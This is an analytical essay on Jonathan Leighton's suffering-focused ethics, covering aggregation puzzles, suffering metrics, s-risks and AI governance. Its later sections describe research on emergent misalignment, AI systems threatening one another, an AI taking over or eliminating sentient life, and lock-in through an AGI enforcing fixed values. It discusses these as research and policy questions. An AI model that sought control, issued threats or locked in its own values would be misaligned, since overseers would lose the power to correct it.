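If every step makes things worse, the mild headaches at the end are worse than the torture at the start. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step doesn't make things worse. If it is the step across 10,000 units, one person suffering 10,001 units would be worse than any number of people suffering 9,999.

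The philosopher Gustafsson (2022) raises a different objection in *Against negative utilitarianism*. He accepts that many familiar objections, like the one about destroying the world, have counterparts that are just as troubling for classical utilitarians, so he looked for a case that has none. In outcome A, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss and then feels one pinprick. In outcome B, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else spends the century feeling neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is two billion and the torture is as bad as a billion pinpricks, A contains twice as much pain as B. A negative utilitarian who simply adds up pain must therefore choose B, even though A is more equal and involves no torture, and almost everyone would prefer it.

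Vinding replies that this works only if pinpricks can add up to more than torture. Many people with suffering-focused views reject that premise, and he cites Leighton's 2011 book as an example. The reply succeeds for xNU+ because the "x" rules out choosing B. The citation also suggests that Leighton already refused to add up small pains in 2011, and that the 2023 theory continues the book's position on this point, though not in its treatment of existence.

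Vinding adds that the classical utilitarian gets Gustafsson's case right only by luck. If we take the bliss out of A and leave the pinpricks, both kinds of utilitarian must choose the torture. His own counterpart compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a neutral century followed by a tiny pain. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else has tiny pains and tiny pleasures that balance out, followed by two more tiny pleasures. A classical utilitarian counts each of these others as three tiny units better off than in the first outcome, and so must accept the torture if there are enough of them.

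Gustafsson answers that we may be imagining the pleasures as too weak, and that at the right intensity most people would gain from the second outcome. Vinding says this assumes what a classical utilitarian needs to prove. Vinding's argument is stronger, because each case looks absurd mainly to people who reject the theory's account of what benefits someone. Gustafsson therefore hasn't found a problem that only negative utilitarians face.

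### The price of a threshold

Gustafsson poses a separate case to people who, like Leighton, treat extreme suffering as special. In outcome C, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person has the briefest and mildest pain that still counts as severe. In outcome D, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. Someone who gives severe pain lexical priority, so that no amount of lesser pain can outweigh it, must prefer D.

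Vinding suggests two replies. One is to accept a sharp threshold and argue that every theory has one somewhere. For example, a classical utilitarian thinks that a barely noticeable pain is worse than any number of neutral states, even though the step between them is tiny. But neutral states have no disvalue, however many there are, while a century of nearly severe pain has a great deal, so the comparison doesn't make D easier to accept.

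The other reply is that extreme suffering can be worse than any number of mild pains without any sharp line between them. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this means giving up either transitivity or completeness, which are both plausible principles. Transitivity means that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Completeness means that we can always rank any two outcomes or call them equal.

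Leighton seems willing to give up completeness. He claims only that suffering of "significantly lower intensity" can't add up to unbearable suffering, and he thinks there is often no rational, non-arbitrary way to compare cases that differ in both intensity and numbers. The spectrum argument depends on a comparison at each step, so it fails if some steps can't be compared. But then his ethics gives no answer in the middle of the range, where many real choices lie. Leighton admits that a ministry choosing between a few patients in severe pain and many in moderate pain has to settle for a balance that most people find reasonable.

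The debate revived in 2025, when a defender of the threshold argued that utilitarians don't have to believe that enough happiness can offset any suffering. They can add up welfare without putting every experience on a single number line. Extreme suffering could rank before everything else, much as every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B in a dictionary. This is logically correct, but it shows only that the view is coherent. To support the view, the defender used a thought experiment in which you live through everyone's life and must decide whether to accept 70 years of the worst possible torture for any amount of bliss afterwards. Many people would refuse. Critics reply that nobody can picture a trillion years of bliss, so a refusal might mean that the amount needed is enormous, not that no amount would be enough.

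*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* responds to this defence with a dilemma. If the threshold concerns intensity, a mugger who threatens to put one person through extreme suffering could get you to inflict suffering just short of extreme on a million others, and then on any number more. If it concerns the total amount of suffering, many small pains can cross it together. It might then be fine to poke one person with a paperclip in exchange for ice cream, but wrong to poke 100 people. The answer could even depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago.

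In a comment, the defender answered that "barely less than extreme" suffering feels very different from the extreme kind. Suffering might lessen at every step without ever reaching the ordinary range, just as subtracting 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on from 1 never gets below 1/2. This would block the spectrum argument, but it is a claim about how pain feels, and there is little evidence for it. He conceded elsewhere that if small changes in the cause of a pain make only small differences to the experience, his view is more or less refuted.

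Risk makes strict lexical priority even harder to follow, because almost any choice might slightly change the chance that someone suffers terribly. Even someone choosing an ice cream would have to work out that chance first and use taste only to break a tie. Leighton's "+" protects people from such demands, which is another reason it can't be a minor addition to the theory.

A more moderate view, which came up in the discussion of the 2021 post, is that bliss can outweigh torture in principle, but only in astronomical amounts. This keeps most of the practical priorities and avoids a sharp line. Leighton would still reject it, because it puts happiness and suffering on one scale.

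### Measuring suffering

Leighton's doubts about aggregation also apply to the measures governments use to set health priorities. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by health, so a year in full health counts as 1 and a year of illness counts as less. Disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) measure loss by adding the years people lose to early death and the years they live with a condition, with the second figure weighted by the condition's severity from 0 to 1.

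He objects that both measures mainly value length of life. A planner who maximises QALYs will save a 40-year-old before a 60-year-old, and a healthy athlete before someone of the same age with diabetes. Leighton also thinks QALYs treat suffering only as something that lowers the value of a life. If planners applied them to whole populations, several people with a terrible chronic illness could count for more than one healthy person. He grants that this is more a theoretical criticism than a description of how economists use QALYs. In the later article, he notes that some versions give negative values to states worse than death.

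His criticism of DALYs is more practical. The average weights level off at about 0.6 or 0.7 even for some of the most disabling conditions. Researchers set them by asking healthy people to compare illnesses they have never had. When a patient in agony commits suicide, the years of life lost can add more to the total than the suffering that led to it. Leighton considers the newer WELLBY a step forward. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. But moving someone from 1 to 2 counts no more than moving someone from 8 to 9.

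The Lancet commission that OPIS drew on for its morphine campaign had proposed a suffering-adjusted life-year, modelled on the DALY. Leighton would remove the years lost to death and keep the rest as Years Lived with Suffering (YLS), weighted by intensity. He also proposes Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS), for suffering of about 7 out of 10 or higher, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES), for about 9 or higher. He wants these to supplement the existing measures and make the worst suffering more visible, without any major shift of resources away from patients in moderate distress.

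An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 100 patients each have three one-hour attacks of extreme pain a day for 56 days a year. Each patient spends 168 hours, or 7 days, in extreme pain, and the group spends 700 days. With a disability weight of 0.6 during attacks, they lose 700 ÷ 365 × 0.6 = 1.15 healthy years. Another 60 people have a mild condition all year with a weight of 0.02, so they lose 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 healthy years.

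| Measure | 100 patients with attacks | 60 people with the mild condition |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| Extreme suffering, counting hours in pain | 700 days | 0 |
| Extreme suffering, counting every day with an attack | 5,600 days | 0 |

Measured in DALYs, the mild condition is a slightly larger problem than the attacks, though a weight of 0.63 for the attacks would reverse the result. But weights can't exceed 1, so even the worst hour imaginable can't count for more than 50 hours of the mild condition. DLES removes that limit by leaving out the mild condition.

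The example also shows that the counting rule matters, since one rule gives eight times as many days as the other. Parra (2024), in *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*, counts time in pain and estimates that patients worldwide spend 13,600 person-years annually at 9 out of 10 or above, which is nearly 5 million days. A later paper, which came up in discussion of Parra's work, used the same rule but put the total at about 3.1 million. Counting every day with an attack might better reflect how patients live, including their dread of the next attack, but it would treat a day with one attack the same as a day with eight.

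QRI notes that the Global Burden of Disease study, the main international source of DALY figures, gives migraine a weight of 0.44 and omits cluster headache because it is rare. According to *Most painful condition known to mankind*, Mario Peres, the president-elect of the International Headache Society, has suggested adding cluster headache as a separate category. That would be easier than introducing a new measure, but it would leave the ceiling on weights in place.

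Leighton's measures depend on people rating their own suffering, so one person's 10 may be another's 7. Cluster headache patients, who know how bad pain can get, give other pains lower scores than they otherwise might. Leighton suggests calibrating the scale with data from people who have had several painful conditions, or defining 10 as the point at which someone would choose to die if they could.

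The cut-offs also bring back the problem of thresholds. A drug that reduces pain from 9.0 to 8.9 would remove all of a patient's days of extreme suffering, while one that reduces it from 8.9 to 7.0 would change neither DLES nor YLSS. The weighted YLS would reflect the second drug's benefit, which is a good reason to publish all three. But none of them counts death as a loss. If a patient in agony dies, the recorded suffering falls just as it would if a doctor had relieved the pain, so a ministry would still need QALYs or DALYs to tell the two apart.

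## Future suffering, governance and AI, 2022 to 2026

Leighton designed those measures for suffering that people endure today. While his second book was going to press, he began writing about suffering in the distant future, which other suffering-focused researchers had studied for several years. Their central concept is the s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

### S-risks

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor introduced the standard definition in 2016, in work for the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* quotes it as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Tobias Baumann, who went on to co-found the Center for Reducing Suffering with Magnus Vinding, sorted s-risks into three types in 2018:

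- An incidental s-risk is a side effect of someone's pursuit of another goal. A future civilisation might run its economy on vast numbers of digital minds, or simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain. Whether digital minds could suffer at all is disputed.
- An agential s-risk is deliberate. A sadistic dictator might gain control of advanced technology, or two powerful AI systems in conflict might carry out threats against each other.
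- A natural s-risk needs no agent. Animals on other planets might be suffering from hunger, disease and predators, as wild animals do on Earth, with nobody willing to help them.

The case for putting s-risks first depends on how likely the worst futures are and how much worse they are than ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary future contains 1 unit of extreme suffering, and there is a 1% chance of a future with 10,000 units. The terrible future contributes 100 units in expectation, so cutting its probability by a tenth prevents 10 units, while abolishing extreme suffering in all the ordinary futures prevents about 1. But if the chance is one in a million, the terrible future contributes 0.01 units and the priorities reverse. Nobody knows the real probability or scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that industrial technology led to factory farming, but acknowledges that there is no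 direct evidence of s-risks and that most agents have little reason to want more suffering.

Leighton accepts that s-risks matter but thinks preventing them is too modest an aim. In a late 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he complained that people tolerate smaller risks of extreme suffering more easily, although the experience is just as awful for each victim. He wanted to prevent any extreme suffering, as far as possible.

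That can't settle where to spend money, because OPIS wants to spare as many individuals as its means allow, and an s-risk would have far more victims than present suffering does. Leighton also needs to argue that present suffering is more certain or easier to prevent. He partly does this by arguing that we already have the technical means to relieve most of it, apart from the suffering of wild animals.

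Leighton's methods also differ from those of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which mainly does research on AI systems. He wants to change the values behind laws and institutions. In his forum profile, he describes OPIS's larger goal as promoting "compassionate ethics in governmental decision-making" and says that OPIS now puts more of its effort into this.

### The argument with MacAskill over lock-in

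Much of the 2022 essay replies to William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, whose book *What We Owe the Future* came out that summer. Leighton and MacAskill disagreed about value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs society so firmly that people can hardly change it later.

MacAskill wrote that locking in Nazism or Stalinism would have been nightmarish, but that locking in the values of any other time or place would also be "terrible in many respects". He preferred to leave the question of values open while humanity reflected, for centuries if necessary. He also worried that people who tried to fix values through advanced AI might lose control of it. If everyone knew that lock-in was ruled out, he argued, nobody would need to neglect safety in a race to achieve it first.

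Leighton replied that we may not have centuries, because totalitarian governments could use AI to entrench themselves much sooner, and even a partial lock-in could be hard to escape. He also thought we already know the core principles well enough to start entrenching them: extreme suffering is terrible whoever experiences it, people have physical and emotional needs, causing harm violates strong intuitions, and cooperation usually serves everyone best.

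MacAskill's later work supports him on timing. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, MacAskill argues that events fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes could shape the very long-term future. One of his examples is a dominant power that wants to keep its constitution forever. It could train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most mental tasks, to enforce the constitution, and give it command of robot police and soldiers. It could then store copies of the AGI in several places and regularly reload the original to check that the goals of later versions had not changed.

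That example also shows why a mistake would be so dangerous, since the check that prevents drift would also prevent moral improvement. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill believes that the best possible future is a very narrow target, so values fixed early would probably miss it. Leighton can answer that he is trying to rule out the worst futures, which takes much less moral knowledge than finding the best one. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly observes that most moral views support preventing severe suffering, even though they differ about what is good.

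The agreement breaks down when the principles are applied to hard cases. An AI designed to prevent extreme suffering wherever possible might conclude that it should end all sentient life, as R. N. Smart's ruler could. Leighton's principle about harm is meant to prevent this, but the people who wrote the constitution would have to balance the two principles correctly at the first attempt. He concedes that there is no objectively correct procedure for such decisions, and xNU+ leaves many comparisons unsettled. An AI that enforced it would have to fill those gaps, and people might be unable to revise its answers.

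Leighton also finds it puzzling that MacAskill regards moral status as an open question, since in his view any being that can suffer deserves concern. But this leaves open which beings can suffer, which is the difficult question for AI systems. Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind take disagreement on this question seriously in a paper on the politics of AI consciousness. According to a newsletter summary by Will, Mitch and colleagues, they want continuing public deliberation so that people can agree on how to treat AI even if they never agree on whether it is conscious. Adopting a permanent answer now would end that deliberation early.

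Training an AI to care about suffering also carries a technical risk, because a small error could reverse the goal. Most other training mistakes would not produce an AI that aims to increase suffering, since most possible AI goals have nothing to do with it. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such a reversal a "near miss" and cites a harmless precedent. OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce them instead. Leighton argues that if humanity may lose control of AI anyway, we should build in the right values beforehand, but a near miss could make that worse than building in no concern for suffering at all.

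MacAskill therefore has the stronger argument about entrenching a whole ethics, but people could still try to entrench only a ban on deliberately creating extreme suffering and leave everything else open to revision. If the ban turned out to be mistaken, they would lose whatever benefits required such suffering, which is a much smaller risk than fixing a complete theory. Much of what Leighton proposes doesn't require lock-in. He wants people to relieve suffering now, partly because an AGI might learn its values from how we treat one another and animals, though he doesn't call this the most likely scenario.

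### *Compassionate Governance*

The essay announced a report and a full-length film about what governments could do. The report appeared in June 2025 as *Compassionate Governance: A Strategic Guide to Preventing and Alleviating Global Suffering*. OPIS (2025) announced it as a wide-ranging work covering ethics, game theory, conflict resolution, complex systems and AI.

The guide's main political recommendations concern how governments make decisions. OPIS wants more citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue and propose policy, because it thinks they would make decisions more transparent and focus them on issues rather than party platforms. It would also replace first-past-the-post elections with systems that represent voters better, and it favours "open-source government". The guide also lists many specific policies to prevent suffering in humans, animals and possibly machines.

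Better representation won't necessarily reduce suffering, since an assembly of people who are indifferent to farmed animals will probably recommend policies that disregard them. Animals and future beings have no vote in any of these systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees some reason for optimism because political systems with more compromise make it easier for a minority who care about powerless beings to win concessions. This supports such reforms as a foundation, but someone still has to persuade the minority's opponents to make those concessions.

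OPIS argues that humans should strive to keep control of AI. It draws on the AI ethicist Nell Watson, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spoke at the launch, alongside the co-founders of ProVeg, which promotes plant-based food, and Combatants for Peace, a movement of Israelis and Palestinians. Leighton wrote in 2022 that if an AGI did take over, it should resemble the most compassionate benevolent dictator, but the guide puts more weight on preventing a takeover.

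### The 2026 paper on AI and suffering

Leighton developed the AI argument in July 2026 in a paper with David Veldran. As Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, summarise it, the underlying problem is "not primarily technical but one of values", because societies fail to make preventing suffering a priority. They divide the risks into three classes:

- **Human misuse of AI.** Governments could use it for surveillance and repression, and companies could use it to make factory farms more efficient.
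- **Uncontrolled, misaligned AI.** A system whose goals conflict with ours might exploit humans as a resource, or inflict suffering to make them comply.
- **Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values.** A system might faithfully adopt society's present values and expand factory farming, spread wild animals and their suffering, or create digital minds that suffer.

They recommend that policymakers and developers prioritise suffering prevention in AI governance and development, assess how AI systems affect suffering, ensure responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. These are general goals. Assessing the effects on suffering, for example, requires someone to decide whose suffering counts and how to measure it. Leighton's own measures depend on people's reports, which animals and AI systems can't provide in the same way.

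The third class is the most distinctive part of the paper. Researchers often describe alignment as getting AI to share human values, but most societies that hold those values also run factory farms. Leighton and Veldran conclude that aligning AI with present values could preserve such practices and even make them permanent. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart describes how this might happen. An AI that takes control of the main institutions could share the common human indifference to animals. A small group could use AI to seize power and intensify factory farming. Job losses could leave animal advocates with no time or money to campaign.

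But alignment with human values need not lead there. Many people buy meat from factory farms because it is cheap, and would accept a substitute that tasted as good and cost less. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* suggests that advanced AI could help to produce cultured meat, or farm animals that enjoy their lives. The danger is therefore greatest where treating animals kindly requires a sacrifice, or where people value the source of the harm for itself, as some value undisturbed nature. The same piece also warns that the values AI systems learn before humans hand decisions over to them may be our last chance to influence how animals fare.

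The paper's table lists the "'benevolent' elimination of sentient life" among the risks from misaligned AI, with the first word in quotation marks. This entry bears directly on the oldest objection to Leighton's ethics, because an AI that did this would be carrying out Smart's thought experiment. Leighton evidently regards that outcome as a failure rather than a logical conclusion of his view.

But painless elimination would prevent suffering, so elimination is an odd entry in a list of suffering risks. Leighton and Veldran may assume elimination would be painful or terrifying in practice, or they may count the loss of life as bad in itself. The second reading fits the "+" in xNU+, which protects people's wish to go on living. The entry covers all sentient life, however, and Leighton's theory gives animals weaker protection, so the theory does not clearly explain the whole entry.

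### Has AI governance overlooked suffering?

The paper's title refers to a claim that AI governance has largely overlooked large-scale intense suffering. For animals, the official documents mostly support this claim. Stewart and Ronen Bar reviewed EU and UN frameworks in 2025 and found that they systematically left out animals' interests. The main text of the EU's AI Act has no substantive provision for animals. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics mentions animal welfare in its preamble, and Serbia's 2023 guidelines call for AI in harmony with the well-being of animals. Stewart knows of no other national guidelines that do so.

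Two recent documents show signs of change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes risks to non-human welfare among the systemic risks it names. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, lists the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among the considerations Claude should weigh. Both are brief mentions in long documents, and neither document makes preventing suffering an overriding aim.

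The claim is too strong when applied to humans. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and Leighton and Veldran's table lists products that exploit vulnerabilities. Lawmakers and companies also work to reduce the risks of bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They justify this work by appealing to safety, security or rights, but it would still prevent suffering. Leighton and Veldran are right that few people in AI governance make suffering an explicit goal, and this gap matters most where the victims have no recognised rights.

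The Center for Reducing Suffering draws a similar conclusion with more modest claims. Its paper *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a field of research that would bring together work on warfare, public health, animals, concentrated power and the possible welfare of AI systems. Researchers would rank problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. They would also examine whether changes to existing proposals, such as safety evaluations, would make them better at reducing suffering. The proposal does not require suffering to be the only concern, or even the highest one, so it can appeal to people who reject xNU+. However, it is a plan for research and has not yet shown that a focus on suffering would lead to different policies.

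Stewart proposes amending the EU's AI Act so that mandatory risk assessments include animals and the law bans systems that directly inflict suffering on them. He would base the amendment on EU treaty law, which already requires policymakers to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings when making policy on technological development. He would also give animals dedicated representatives on the UN's advisory body on AI.

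### The technical alternative

The Center on Long-Term Risk takes a narrower approach. In its *2025 Plans*, it wrote that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks work through AI companies, safety researchers and government AI safety institutes. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its experiments on how language models acquire malicious personas. The center's researchers helped discover "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. They also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, developers instruct the model to behave badly, so that it associates the behaviour with the instruction and is less likely to repeat it when the instruction is absent.

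The group's more theoretical work is about conflict between AI systems. One idea in this work is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off. For example, suppose one AI might threaten to torture digital minds to extract concessions from another. The second AI's designers could train it to respond to threats against a worthless token exactly as it would to threats of torture. The first AI then gains just as much by threatening the token, and if bargaining fails, it destroys the token and nobody suffers.

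This is a good counterexample to the idea that the problem is mainly one of values, because both sides have a selfish reason to agree and neither has to become more compassionate. But the technique doesn't help animals on factory farms, which have no AI to bargain for them, and it can't stop an aligned AI from carrying out its owners' cruel practices. Like Leighton, the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that ordinary alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, partly because aligned AI could serve malevolent people.

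Both approaches could backfire. Campaigners who persuade people to value more kinds of beings might encourage a future civilisation to create those beings in huge numbers, many of them with miserable lives. People with a crude understanding of suffering-focused views might take drastic action based on poor predictions. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found that efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements could sometimes undermine them, and it studies such effects before recommending anything. OPIS's public campaigns have less protection against backfiring because Leighton cannot control how listeners apply his message.

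### Present harms and uncertain futures

Other critics think distant or speculative suffering already gets too much attention. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026), published three months before Leighton and Veldran's paper, uses the same "blind spot" metaphor for the opposite complaint, that AI ethics has shifted its attention away from documented harms to people and towards the moral status of future machines. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions about superintelligence weaken practical governance.

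Neither work is a response to Leighton, and he can accept part of the criticism. His paper with Veldran includes surveillance, unemployment and addictive products, and factory farming is as well documented as any harm to humans. In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* (2026), a magazine article from the same month, Leighton connects autonomous weapons with dying patients who can't get morphine. The criticism is stronger when applied to digital suffering, where nobody can yet identify a victim. A regulator with a small staff has to choose which risks to address, and a long, undifferentiated table of them is little help.

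A deeper objection is that nobody can predict how today's actions will affect the distant future, so trying to reduce suffering might just as easily increase it. Philosophers call this cluelessness. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that we can still look for events that would lock in bad conditions, because we only have to predict the nearer future leading up to them. We can also leave later generations better prepared to act on what they learn.

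In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding imagines a general who could immediately stop soldiers from torturing people but has no idea what the long-term consequences would be. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. This is a convincing reason to relieve immediate suffering, including the pain that OPIS has campaigned about since 2016. It is much less help to an official choosing between two AI laws when compassionate people could support either.
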